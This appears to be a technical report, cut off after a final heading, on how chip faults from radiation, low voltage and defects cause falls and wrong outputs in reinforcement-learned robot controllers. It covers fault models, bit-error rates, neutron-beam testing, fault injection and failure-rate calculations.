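# How hardware faults affect learned robot controllers: falls, failed tasks and wrong performance figures

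## Learned robot controllers and the hardware faults that reach them

A learned robot controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a robot's body into commands for its motors. Engineers train it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each and gradually shifts towards those that score well. The trained network is called the robot's *policy*. On a robot that carries its own computer, the policy runs on a chip many times a second. That chip can make errors, for example when a bit flips in memory or a multiplication gives the wrong product. Often there is no error message, and the motors receive a wrong command.

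Few studies examine what happens after a fault reaches a learned controller, and nearly all of them use simulated robots. *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators* (Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues, 2024) describes the central experiment, in which a real chip in a neutron beam controlled walking bodies in a physics simulator, so physical faults led to simulated falls.

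### One control step

A *control step* is one cycle of reading the robot's state, running the policy and sending the command. *Walker2D*, a task in Gymnasium, a public library of reinforcement learning test problems, is a convenient example because its body is simple. It has a torso on two legs and moves only forwards, backwards, up and down. It was one of the four bodies in the beam study, which used an older version of the task than the one described here. On that study's hardware, a step runs as follows.

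1. The simulator reports the state of the body as 17 numbers. Eight give the height and tilt of the torso and the angles of the six joints, and nine give the matching speeds, including the forward speed.
2. A host computer (a Raspberry Pi) converts these numbers to 8-bit integers and sends them to an accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic. The accelerator in the beam study was Google's Coral Edge TPU, which draws at most 2 watts.
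3. The accelerator multiplies the inputs by the policy's weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and feeds the results into the next layer of the network.
4. Six numbers come out. The host converts them back into torques between −1 and 1, one for each joint.
5. The simulator applies the torques for 0.008 seconds and calculates where the body is now. Those positions and speeds are the 17 inputs of the next step.

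Bodmann and colleagues used publicly available policies from Stable-Baselines3, a software library whose default network for this training method has two layers of 256 units. For the walker, a network of that size needs only 17 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 6 = 71,424 multiplications per step. A full run of 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, takes about 71 million multiplications, and a fault can affect any of them. The Edge TPU accelerator keeps the weights in its own memory between steps, and its input buffers and multiplying array have no error correction.

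The arrangement is a *closed loop* because the output of each step affects the input of the next. If a fault causes a wrong torque that bends a knee too far, the next set of measurements includes the excess bend, and the policy has a chance to respond. But the body may still be out of place 8 milliseconds later, when the chip is working correctly again, and every later step then starts from a state that a fault-free run would not have reached.

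### Reward, return and training

The score for a single step is the *reward*. For the walker it is, by default,

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques),

where the 1 is a bonus for being upright and the last term discourages needlessly violent movement. A run ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees). The sum of the rewards over a run is the *return*, the usual performance figure in reinforcement learning. A walker that keeps up 3 metres per second for all 1,000 steps earns a return of roughly 4,000. If it falls at step 400 it earns about 1,600, and if it stands still without falling it earns about 1,000. The return therefore mixes two things that a safety tester would rather keep apart, speed and staying upright.

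The policies in the beam study came from soft actor-critic training, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe in full. It trains two kinds of network side by side. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. The training program stores every step the robot takes, draws batches of these stored steps, corrects the critic's estimates with them, and then adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. Its goal is to maximize

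the expected sum over all steps of *r*(*s*, *a*) + *α* *H*(*π*(· | *s*)),

where *r* is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, *π* is the policy, *H* is its entropy (a measure of how random its choice of action is in that state) and *α* sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. The entropy term keeps the policy from settling too early on one way of moving. After training only the actor needs to run on the robot. Haarnoja and colleagues also switched the randomness off for evaluation and used the average action, so that the same state always gives the same command. That is convenient for fault testing, since any difference in the command then points to a fault.

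### What makes a chip compute wrongly

One cause of hardware faults is particles from space, which hit the atmosphere and produce other particles, mainly neutrons. About 13 neutrons per hour reach each square centimetre of ground. A neutron that strikes a transistor can flip a stored bit. It can also cause a brief spike of current in a logic circuit, and if the circuit captures the spike, an operation gives a wrong result. Alpha particles from the chip's packaging have the same effect, according to *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty processors at Google. A strike may corrupt a single bit or, according to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on protecting the training of language models, as many as hundreds of lines of memory cells. It does not damage the circuit, and earlier strikes do not make the next one more likely to cause an error.

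Designers can cause faults themselves by lowering the supply voltage to extend battery life. Power consumption rises with the square of the voltage, and the saving can matter on a robot. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that computing took over half of the total power on four-legged machines. At low voltage, memory cells hold their contents less securely and some bits flip. In logic circuits, signals travel more slowly while the clock speed stays the same, so the chip may record a result before the final value has arrived. The high-order bits of a sum are wrong most often, because they depend on carries from the bits below and tend to arrive last. Errors in these bits are also the largest, since the top bit of an 8-bit number is worth 128 times as much as the bottom one. *CREATE* derives this pattern of errors from a detailed timing analysis of a circuit design, and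 reports that it agrees with earlier measurements on chips.

Some chips are defective from the start or become defective within weeks or months. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 chips in a million in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, at least ten times the industry's target. About 1,000 in a million give wrong results without any warning. In Google's tests, the median rate for these chips was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or roughly one every seven weeks of continuous checking, far above the rate from radiation. These figures are for data-centre chips, and it would be rash to apply them to the small accelerators in robots.

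A permanent defect can cause errors that come and go. Vavelidou and colleagues found that a defective processor can execute the same instruction twice on the same inputs and get different answers, depending on what else it is doing. Testing a single instruction could reproduce the errors on only one of the defective servers they analysed. The other permanent causes are wear with age and mistakes in the chip's design.

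### Masked faults, silent data corruption and crashes

A fault in a running program can have one of three outcomes. The first is a *masked fault*, which leaves the output unchanged, for example because the program never uses the corrupted value or multiplies it by zero. Multiplication by zero is common in neural networks, where many units output zero for a given input. If a bit flips in a weight that multiplies such a unit's output, the flip has no effect in that step, but it may change the result a few steps later when the unit becomes active.

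A fault may also make the program stop or hang. Papers in the field usually list this *crash* as a "detected unrecoverable error". The remaining outcome is *silent data corruption*, in which the program finishes normally and reports no problem but delivers a wrong output. For the walker, that means six torques that arrive on time and in the right format, with at least one of them wrong.

If a robot staggers and then recovers, the fault was not masked in this sense, because the output was wrong even though the policy later compensated for it.

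Crashes are manageable because a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm when a program stops responding, can detect them and put the robot into a safe position while the computer restarts. Bodmann and colleagues therefore rank crashes as less serious than silent corruption. They add that someone has to provide the safe position, which is not easy for a two-legged robot in mid-stride.

Silent corruption produces no error signal for the host to react to. The host also cannot compare the torques with the correct ones, because it relies on the accelerator to compute them. In the laboratory, Bodmann and colleagues detected errors by comparing each output with one computed beforehand without faults. A robot in a warehouse meets situations for which no such record exists, and its only general way to check a result is to compute it again, which takes time and power. A simple range check is of limited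 help, since a torque can be badly wrong and still fall within the allowed range.

Hardware faults are also hard to identify after the event. A particle strike leaves no mark on the circuit, so the resulting fall may look like a slip or the result of a poorly trained policy. Even lasting defects are hard to confirm. Vendors could not reproduce any wrong behaviour in 36% of the suspect chips that Google sent back to them for analysis.

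### Broken motors are a different problem

There is a good deal of research on "fault-tolerant locomotion", but most of it addresses a different problem from the one in this report. In *TOLEBI*, for example, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid's policy to cope with two motor failures: a joint that locks in place, and a joint that loses power and swings freely. During training in simulation, 90% of the simulated robots had one of their twelve leg joints disabled in one of these ways. A second, small network learned to infer from the body's movements which joint had failed, and passed its estimate to the policy.

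The method worked well for locked joints. In simulation, the share of runs in which the robot kept going for at least 20 seconds rose from 8% with an earlier policy to 81%. With unpowered joints it rose from 22% to 53%, but no run succeeded when the failed joint was the knee or the one that tilts the hip sideways. With no fault, the share fell slightly, from 99% to 96%. Lee and colleagues then showed the real robot, the 100-kilogram TOCABI, walking on flat ground and going down stairs with a disabled joint, which is better physical evidence than almost anything available on computation faults.

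Lee and colleagues injected no faults into the computation, so their tests do not show how the policy would handle chip faults. In all these tests the policy's arithmetic was correct and the fault was in the robot's body. A locked knee stays locked, so its effects show up in the measurements step after step, and a healthy network can learn to work around them. A computation fault may be gone before any estimator has gathered enough evidence to detect it. Worse, it can occur inside the network that is supposed to compensate. Some benefit might still carry over, since a single wrong torque resembles a very brief motor failure.

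The term "hardware fault" can refer to a fault in the chip that runs the policy or in the machine that the policy controls. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) covers the second kind, retraining policies after simulated faults in the machine. Sensor failures are a separate case, in which the policy computes correctly from false measurements. Readers of any paper on fault tolerance therefore need to check where the fault occurs.

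### Why the falls are surprising

A learned controller can be expected to tolerate a wrong result for two reasons. The policy runs again within milliseconds on fresh measurements, so it can correct the error. The network also has tens of thousands of weights, so any one multiplication should have little effect on the output. Xie and colleagues give both reasons and add that several different actions are often acceptable at a given moment. Results from their main test bed, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, support this expectation. The controller's success rate dropped noticeably only when about one bit in 10,000 was wrong.

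Soft actor-critic policies are known for being robust. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot, Minitaur, for about two hours on a flat floor. It then walked up and down a slope, pushed through a pile of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs, without having trained on any of these. They attribute this robustness to the entropy term.

Bodmann and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their beam study that feedback controllers learned by soft actor-critic "are not able to reject disturbances". Their hardest case was Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a simulated body with arms, legs and 17 joint torques to control. Of the *Humanoid* runs in which the chip's output was visibly wrong, 82.86% stopped early, which they take to mean that the humanoid fell.

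That is too strong as a general statement, given what Minitaur did. The percentage also leaves out masked faults, so it is not the chance that a neutron strike brings the robot down. But the results are less contradictory than they look, because the experiments differ. A block of wood disturbs the body while the policy still computes correctly, whereas a fault in the chip disturbs the policy itself, either for one step or for every step until something rewrites the memory. A Minecraft agent that takes a wrong step also cannot lose its balance. Whether feedback and spare capacity protect a robot plausibly depends on how long the fault lasts, how far it shifts the torques, and how much time the body has before it tips over.

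## Deciding which faults to test

Most tests of learned controllers use *fault injection*, in which a program deliberately flips bits while the policy runs and the tester observes the robot's behavior. The tester must first choose where the fault occurs, how long it lasts and how many bits it changes. Each choice imitates a physical cause, but some combinations don't match any real fault. For example, corrupting 80 weights for one step and then restoring them matches neither a particle strike nor a memory running at low voltage.

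### Where the fault sits

*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) injected faults into two simulated tasks. In the *grid world*, an agent moves up, down, left or right across a board of cells and must reach a goal without stepping into a trap. The researchers trained two kinds of policy for this task, a lookup table and a neural network, stored both as 8-bit numbers and repeated each test 1,000 times. The other task was flying a drone in PEDRA, a simulator with realistic indoor scenes. A neural network takes the image from the drone's front camera and picks one of 25 actions. The drone has no destination, and its score is the average distance it flies before hitting something.

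The grid world and drone policies pick an action from a list, so a small numerical error has no effect unless it changes which action scores highest. The walker's policy outputs six torques instead, and an error in the last layer can shift a torque by any amount, large or small. Results from the grid world and the drone may therefore look better than a walking robot's would.

The possible places for a fault are much the same in all these systems.

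- **Input.** A particle strike on the input buffer corrupts one of the measurements on its way into the network. The fault disappears when the host sends the next set.
- **Weight.** A cell flips in the memory that holds the trained network. On a chip that keeps its weights between steps, as the Edge TPU does, the wrong weight takes part in every later step.
- **Intermediate value.** The output of one layer waits in a buffer for the next layer, and a strike corrupts it there. The next step overwrites it.
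- **Arithmetic unit.** A multiplication or a sum comes out wrong because of a current spike, a late signal or a defect in the circuit.

Software has no direct access to the arithmetic unit, so testers imitate its faults by changing its results. Wan and colleagues put a random value into the output buffer. Xie and colleagues flip bits in the sums from each matrix multiplication. Flipping bits can imitate a real circuit's faults more closely, if someone has measured or simulated which bits fail.

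Wan and colleagues left out the chip's control logic, reasoning that the host does most of the scheduling. Control-logic faults are hard to simulate in software. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) points out that simulated bit flips in weights and intermediate values cannot reproduce a corrupted program counter (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) or a corrupted order to move data. Some of these faults will crash the chip, but others could feed the wrong block of data into the network without warning. To include these faults, a tester has to disturb a real chip, for example with neutrons or an electromagnetic pulse.

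### How long it lasts

A *one-step fault* corrupts the computation of only one control step. A *stored fault* is a flipped bit in memory that corrupts every step until something overwrites it. Wan and colleagues call these "Transient-1" and "Transient-M", and in the grid world they found one-step faults nearly harmless by comparison. The same sort of particle strike can cause either fault, depending on whether it hits a value that the chip is about to overwrite or one that it keeps.

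A *stuck-at fault* is a permanent defect that holds a bit at 0 or at 1. It has no effect while the correct value is the same. Wan and colleagues counted about seven times as many 0 bits as 1 bits in the weights of the grid-world network. If defects fall at random, about 88% of stuck-at-1 faults change a bit, compared with 12% of stuck-at-0 faults. As expected, the stuck-at-1 faults did much more damage. A test that uses only one type, or averages over both, is therefore a poor guide to how a defective chip will behave. Even testing both is a simplification, because stuck-at faults are permanent and the defective processors in Google's data centres often produced intermittent errors.

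Low supply voltage is easy to misclassify. Wan and colleagues list it with particle strikes as a cause of passing faults. That fits arithmetic, where a late signal spoils one result and the next may be right, but not memory. Uneven manufacturing leaves some memory cells weaker than others, and the weakest fail first as the voltage drops.

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, describe this with a simple error model. Every bit in the memory receives a random number *u* between 0 and 1, once and for all. The bit is wrong whenever

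*u* ≤ *p*,

where *p* is the error rate at the chosen voltage. Lowering the voltage raises *p*, so the cells that already failed go on failing and others join them. A different chip gets a different set of random numbers.

Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) use the same model for drones in *FortiSky* and stress that these errors are "not transient". Computing a result twice gives the same wrong answer, and rewriting the memory does not help because the new copy goes into the same weak cells. A low-voltage memory error is therefore closer to a stuck-at fault than to a stored one. Unlike a stuck-at fault, though, it goes away when the voltage rises, and the model flips whatever the cell holds instead of forcing it to 0 or 1.

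For the test, this means drawing one map of weak cells, keeping it for the whole run and repeating the run with many other maps, each representing a different chip. *BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023), a simulation study of low-voltage drones, used 500 maps for each case. Drawing a new map at every control step would be a mistake, because the policy would face a different error each time, whereas on a real chip the same weight is wrong at every step (125 times a second for the walker).

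Assuming that weak cells are scattered evenly is also an approximation. Stutz and colleagues show error patterns from two chips, and in one of them the errors line up along the memory's columns. Measurements of the actual chip, if available, are better than random maps.

### What one flip does to a number

The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the chip stores the number. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the scale) and 23 for the fraction. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is too little to affect a robot's behavior. Flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while none of the other 30 flips changes it by more than 1.

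In any ordinary 32-bit weight between −1 and 1, flipping the top exponent bit is catastrophic, while flipping most of the other 31 bits does little. Small tests are therefore unreliable. More than half of all tests with 20 random flips would never touch the top exponent bit, and their results would look reassuring.

Small accelerators usually avoid floating point and instead use *quantization*, which stores a network's numbers in few bits, often as 8-bit integers. If one integer step stands for 0.01, a weight can lie between −1.28 and 1.27, and 0.5 is stored as 50. Flipping the top bit turns 0.5 into −0.78, a change of 1.28, which is the largest a single flip can cause. That is a serious error for a weight of 0.5, but far smaller than the error of about 10³⁸ that a single flip can cause in 32-bit floating point.

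The limit of 1.28 applies only to the stored weight. An 8-bit accelerator still needs wider registers to add up its products. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated such a circuit register by register, using networks that classify images. One network had three fully connected layers, the same type of layer as in the walker's policy. A single bit flip in the 32-bit register that collects the sums changed that network's answer in up to about 25% of cases. Flips in the 8-bit registers had little effect.

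The arithmetic explains much of the difference. A sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers can't exceed about 4.2 million, but the highest bits of a 32-bit register stand for a billion or more, so flipping one of them can make the sum far too large. The circuit then reduces the sum to 8 bits, which turns an oversized sum into the largest 8-bit value, and the next layer receives it as a very strong signal. A tester who flips bits only in the 8-bit weights of a quantized policy will miss this kind of error.

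The range of the number format also matters. In the drone task, Wan and colleagues compared three 16-bit fixed-point formats, which use one bit for the sign, a set number for the whole-number part and the rest for the fraction. The whole-number part had 4, 7 or 10 bits, so the weights could range over roughly ±16, ±128 or ±1,024. Without faults, the drone flew equally well with all three formats. With random bit flips, it consistently flew best with the ±16 format.

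All three formats have 16 bits, so a given error rate flips the same number of bits in each, and only the size of the errors differs. Flipping the top whole-number bit changes a weight by 8 in the format with the narrowest range and by 512 in the one with the widest. The weights fit within the narrowest range, so the wider formats made the errors larger and brought no benefit.

Stutz and colleagues found an even larger effect in an 8-bit image classifier. With 0.05% of the bits wrong, it misclassified 86% of images when a single range covered the whole network, and 5.5% when each layer had a range fitted to its own weights. Without faults, the error rates were 4.6% and 4.4%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference in fault tolerance.

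The tester should inject faults into the policy in the number format it uses on the robot. The policies in the beam study began as 32-bit floating-point networks and were converted to 8-bit ones for the Edge TPU. Flipping bits in the 32-bit versions would test numbers that the chip never holds.

### Why bit error rates mislead

Many papers give the size of a fault as a *bit error rate* (BER), the share of bits that flip. The expected number of flipped bits is

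BER × bits per weight × number of weights.

A policy of 100,000 8-bit weights, somewhat larger than the walker's, has 800,000 bits. In this policy, a BER of 10⁻⁴ means 80 flips at once, and a single flip corresponds to a BER of about 10⁻⁶. Some papers state the rate in per cent, so 0.01% in one is the same as 10⁻⁴ in another.

Bit error rate (BER) is the right measure for low-voltage memory. *BERRY* reports that the rate rises from about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at 86% of the lowest error-free voltage to about 10⁻² at 71%. An ordinary drone policy in that study reached its goal in 88.4% of flights without errors, 84.0% at a BER of 10⁻⁴ and 33% at 10⁻². The policy's parameters take up 1.1 megabytes, so the small drop at 10⁻⁴ came with roughly 900 wrong bits. The same BER would flip about 57 bits in the walker's 71,424 weights. Comparisons between networks should therefore consider both the error rate and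 the number of wrong bits.

The BER also determines whether a tester can leave out memory faults. Xie and colleagues left them out because *error-correcting code*, extra bits stored with each word of memory, can repair them. *FortiSky* argues that standard codes fall short because several bits in one word may be faulty. Both can be right, depending on the BER, because the usual code repairs only one wrong bit per word. At a BER of 1%, Stutz and colleagues calculate that 13.5% of 64-bit words have two or more wrong bits, so the code is of little use. At 10⁻⁴, the same calculation gives about one word in 50,000. The 800,000-bit policy fills 12,500 words, so about one chip in five would have a word that the code cannot repair. The Edge TPU's buffers have no such code, so this reason for leaving out memory faults does not apply to them.

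In *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023) tested how particle strikes affect an AMD chip with 16-nanometre circuits by putting it in a neutron beam. In the memory that holds the chip's configuration, about 95% of the upsets flipped a single bit, and the rest flipped a small cluster of cells. Much larger events were very rare. One strike corrupted most of a memory block, compared with about 10,000 ordinary upsets in that type of memory.

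At the rate measured for that memory, 800,000 bits at sea level would suffer one upset about every 9,000 years. Collecting 80 flips, which is a BER of 10⁻⁴, would take around 700,000 years without a restart, so a BER that high does not represent the effect of radiation on the ground. At airliner altitude the neutron flux can be about 500 times higher, but upsets in a memory this small would still be years apart.

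A policy that fails at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴ may still be quite safe against single strikes on its weights. It is more dangerous to assume that a policy that tolerates 80 wrong weights can also tolerate one strike on the logic, because such a strike may not have the same effect as a flipped weight.

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, compared neutron-beam tests of graphics processors with faults injected in software. These chips run calculations in groups of 32, and a single fault in the circuit that schedules a group can corrupt all 32 results. For a network that detects objects in images, the misdetection rate in the beam was 8.66 times the rate predicted from single-bit flips in software. Software injection nearly matched the beam results once it also replaced whole groups of results with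 random values or zeros. The Edge TPU has a different design, so neither the factor of 8.66 nor the group size of 32 carries over to it. But if a chip computed the walker's 256-unit layers in groups of 32, one fault could corrupt an eighth of a layer.

For arithmetic faults, the BER in Xie and colleagues' tests applies to the bits of computed sums, and new errors appear every time the network runs. The walker's policy computes 518 sums per step. With 24 bits for each sum, as in their circuit, a BER of 10⁻⁴ gives a little over one flip per step, or about 1,200 in different places over a full run. The same BER in memory gives a few dozen flips that stay in the same places. Readers can't judge a test from its BER unless the paper also says which bits the rate covers and how often the test draws new errors.

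The main deployment conditions call for the following faults.

| Condition | Where to inject | How long | How many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal voltage, particle hits memory | Weights; also inputs and intermediate values | Weights: until the memory is rewritten. Others: one step | One bit, occasionally a small cluster |
| Normal voltage, particle hits logic | Sums and layer outputs | One step | One wrong value, or a whole group of wrong values |
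| Low voltage in memory | Everything in that memory | As long as the voltage stays low, always in the same cells | BER for that voltage, with many fixed maps |
| Low voltage in arithmetic | Sums | New errors at every step | BER for that voltage, mostly high-order bits |
| Manufacturing defect or wear | One memory cell or one arithmetic unit | Permanent, sometimes intermittent | One bit, stuck at 0 and at 1 in separate tests |

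## Running the test and turning counts into failure rates

Testers can produce such faults by putting the real chip in a particle beam and waiting for errors, or by injecting them into the running policy or a simulation of the chip. The beam is better for measuring how often errors occur, and fault injection is better for finding out what a particular fault causes.

### The beam test

Bodmann and colleagues ran their test at ChipIR, a neutron facility at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England whose beam resembles the neutrons found naturally in the atmosphere. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second over a 3 by 3 centimetre spot, which was large enough to cover the Edge TPU evenly. The Raspberry Pi host sat 2 metres away on a USB extension, where very few neutrons reached it. Irradiation lasted about 62 hours, not counting setup and checking.

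1. Before the test, compute the correct output for every step of a reference run.
2. In the beam, send the chip one state after another and compare each output with the correct one.
3. Count any difference as silent data corruption and save the data.
4. If the chip or program stops responding, let a watchdog detect it and count a crash.

Each of the four bodies went through this test with and without the simulator. Without it, the host sent the chip a stored series of states, regardless of the chip's output. When the simulator was used, the chip's torques moved the simulated body and so determined the next state. The simulation took up to 80% of the running time, during which the chip was idle. Using stored states was therefore a more efficient way to measure the error rate, but only the runs with the simulator could show how an error affected the robot.

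In a closed loop, one wrong torque changes the robot's later states, so later torques will differ from the reference run even if the chip computes them correctly. The whole run should therefore count as one error. A tester who saves every state can recompute the torques afterwards on a healthy machine to find which steps the chip got wrong, and to distinguish faults that affect one step from faults that stay in memory.

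The main advantage of a beam is that it hits the whole chip, including control logic and buffers that no injection program can reach. Nobody has to guess what a realistic fault looks like. But the tester sees only the outputs, and Jonckers and colleagues point out that a beam test gives little information about how a fault spreads inside the chip. The tester also can't repeat a particular fault to study it.

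Keeping the host outside the beam also affects the results, because on a real robot the same neutrons reach both the host and the accelerator. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, later tested the same type of chip with image classifiers and saw far fewer crashes than silent errors. They attribute this partly to the chip's driver software, which runs entirely on the host. A robot's full computer would probably crash more often than these tests suggest.

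### Fault injection at three levels

The simplest injection tools flip bits in the network's *tensors*, the arrays of numbers that hold its weights and intermediate values. Studies of learned controllers mostly use this method. *FRL-FI* (2022), a study of navigation policies that several agents train jointly, gives the usual reason, which is that such simulations already take a long time, so the injection has to be fast. Flipping weights before a run starts adds no running time. The method also works before anyone has chosen a chip, but only because it ignores how a chip carries out the calculation.

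On a graphics processor, a tester can change the result of a single machine instruction while the program runs on the real chip. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method on language models in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* and could observe crashes as well as wrong answers. The method misses faults in parts that no instruction writes to directly, such as schedulers and some memory buffers, unless the tester imitates their effects.

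The most detailed method simulates the circuit register by register and clock cycle by clock cycle. It can test faults in the control logic, but it is very slow. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate that testing one type of matrix multiplication on a graphics processor this way would take 480,000 hours. The tester also needs the circuit's design, and Coelho and colleagues describe the Edge TPU's public documentation as sparse.

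*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the delay by running the network as ordinary software and simulating the circuit only for the block of a matrix multiplication that the fault hits. On average, this took 6% longer than flipping bits in tensors. The simulated circuit was Gemmini, an openly available design with a grid of multiplying units, the same general arrangement as in the Edge TPU.

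Some of the simulated faults have no equivalent in a tensor. Each unit in the grid has a control bit that marks its incoming data as valid. If a fault clears this bit, the unit skips a multiplication. Another control bit makes the units pass their sums down the column. A fault that sets this bit at the wrong moment corrupts the unit where it occurs and every unit below it.

Tonetto and colleagues also compared the two levels on ten image classifiers with 8-bit numbers. Flipping a bit in a tensor changed the classifier's answer in 2.98% of cases on average, compared with 0.55% when the bit was flipped in the simulated circuit. Tensor flips therefore made the networks look more than five times as vulnerable as they were, and this factor ranged from 1.6 to 11 for individual networks.

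Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found the opposite on graphics processors, where single-bit flips understate the share of serious errors, by a factor of 3.5 even with 16-bit numbers. Both results can be right. Many flips in a circuit disappear before they affect any number that the software uses, so counting every tensor flip as a hardware fault exaggerates how often faults matter. But flipping one bit understates the severity of a circuit fault that corrupts many numbers at once. There is no general correction factor for either error.

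Tensor flips are also a poor way to study crashes. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), a study of a network that selects events for a particle physics experiment, cites a review of 139 papers on neural network reliability. According to that review, most research concentrates on silent errors and neglects crashes and hangs.

Coelho and colleagues combined beam testing with fault injection. They recorded wrong outputs from parts of a network in the beam, then inserted them into the full network in software to see whether the classification changed. A similar method should work for robots. A tester could record a few hundred wrong sets of torques in the beam and replay each one at many moments of a simulated stride. This would suit one-step faults best, because the errors from a stored fault change with the robot's state.

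### From error counts to FIT

A beam test produces a number of errors and a *fluence*, the total number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre. Dividing one by the other gives the *cross-section*,

σ = errors / fluence,

which is an area and can be thought of as the size of the target that the chip presents to neutrons. At the natural rate of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, the number of errors in a billion hours of operation, or failures in time (FIT), is

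FIT = σ × 13 × 10⁹.

Bodmann and colleagues measured the highest rate, 176 FIT, for *Half-Cheetah*, a simulated animal with one front leg and one hind leg. Silent errors accounted for 114 FIT and crashes for 62. The lowest rate, for *Hopper*, a single jumping leg, was 5.26 times smaller. These figures come from the runs without the simulator.

A rate of 114 FIT corresponds to a cross-section of about 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ square centimetres. In the beam, the chip would have a silent error about every 33 seconds and an error of any kind about every 21 seconds. Closed-loop runs therefore have to be short. If a run keeps the chip busy for 20 seconds, it will often contain two errors, and the tester won't know which one caused a fall. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept their rate below one error per 1,000 executions to avoid having two errors in one execution, which would almost never happen to a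 chip on the ground.

The rates with and without the simulator differed by less than 43%. While the simulator ran, the chip sat idle in the beam with the weights still in its memory, and Bodmann and colleagues left the neutrons from these periods out of the fluence. If most errors had come from flipped weights, many of the flips would have happened while the chip was idle, and the rate with the simulator would have been as much as five times higher. I think most errors arose during computation, though the error counts are too small to be sure.

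If that is right, the FIT figure applies only to hours in which the chip is computing. A robot whose accelerator is busy for a fifth of the time would have roughly a fifth of the errors the figure implies. The figure also leaves out errors caused by alpha particles from the packaging, low voltage and defects, because a few dozen hours in a neutron beam barely test for them.

### Checking the published figures

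Bodmann and colleagues state that the beam was about 2 × 10⁹ times as intense as the natural flux. Their own numbers give half of that:

3.5 × 10⁶ × 3,600 / 13 ≈ 9.7 × 10⁸.

The slip doesn't seem to have affected the results. The reported fluence of more than 6.5 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre equals 5.7 million years of exposure on the ground, which fits the stated "more than 5 million years". Coelho and colleagues use the correct factor when they equate 60 seconds of beam with 1,844 years, but they give the total for 266 hours of testing as 258 billion years. It should be 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years.

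The numbers of state variables that Bodmann and colleagues report are also doubtful. They list 15 for Hopper, 16 for Half-Cheetah and 44 for Humanoid, whereas Gymnasium's documentation gives 11 for Hopper, 17 for Half-Cheetah and 376 for the older version of Humanoid.

Bodmann and colleagues attribute the higher error rates of the more complex bodies mainly to the number of operations. With the default network of two 256-unit layers, Half-Cheetah needs about 71,000 multiplications per step and Hopper about 69,000. That 3% difference can't explain why Half-Cheetah's error rate was 5.26 times Hopper's. Humanoid needs about 166,000 multiplications and still had a lower rate than Half-Cheetah. Bodmann and colleagues also suggest that the structure of the model plays a part, but the exact cause of the difference is unclear. A tester should therefore measure the policy that will run on the robot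 rather than scale a rate from another policy by network size.

In the later tests, model size affected the silent error rate only in some cases. Coelho and colleagues tested 18 configurations, including six complete *vision transformers*, networks that split an image into patches and compare them. The larger of two standard versions had 5.31 times the silent error rate of the smaller one. Three versions of another design had almost the same rate as one another, although the largest was 2.59 times the size of the smallest. Few silent errors changed the classification, but this is only weak evidence that they would be harmless in a policy that outputs torques.

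### A fleet of robots

For a single robot, 114 FIT is a very low rate. At 4,000 operating hours a year, it means one silent error in about 2,200 years. For a fleet of 100,000 such robots, the expected number per year is

100,000 × 4,000 × 114 / 10⁹ ≈ 46,

or nearly one a week, plus about 25 crashes. The calculation assumes that the chips compute all the time and that the robots work at sea level. It counts wrong outputs, only some of which lead to a fall.

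Defective chips could well be a bigger problem than radiation. If the robots' chips were defective as often as the processors in Google's data centres, about 100 of the 100,000 robots would silently give wrong results. At the median rate from Google's tests, those 100 would together produce about 330 errors a year. These figures only indicate the scale of the problem. The errors would be easier to find than those from radiation because they would keep occurring in the same robots.

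### From injection results to FIT

Fault injection starts from the assumption that a fault has occurred, so it can't produce a FIT rate by itself. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives the usual formula for adding the missing part:

FIT = sum over all components of (size × share of faults that cause silent errors × raw FIT per megabit).

The size is in megabits, and the raw rate depends on the manufacturing process, the altitude and the surroundings.

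The weights of the Half-Cheetah policy take up 0.57 million bits with the default network. The neutron test of the AMD chip by Agiakatsikas and colleagues implies a raw rate of about 16 FIT per million bits, or about 9 FIT for these weights. Even if every flip led to a wrong torque, that would explain only 9 of the 114 FIT from the beam test. The Edge TPU's memory may be several times more sensitive than the AMD chip's, but the estimate again suggests that the main source of errors is the computation, not the stored weights. If so, a tester who injected faults only into the weights would miss most of the risk.

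### How many runs are enough

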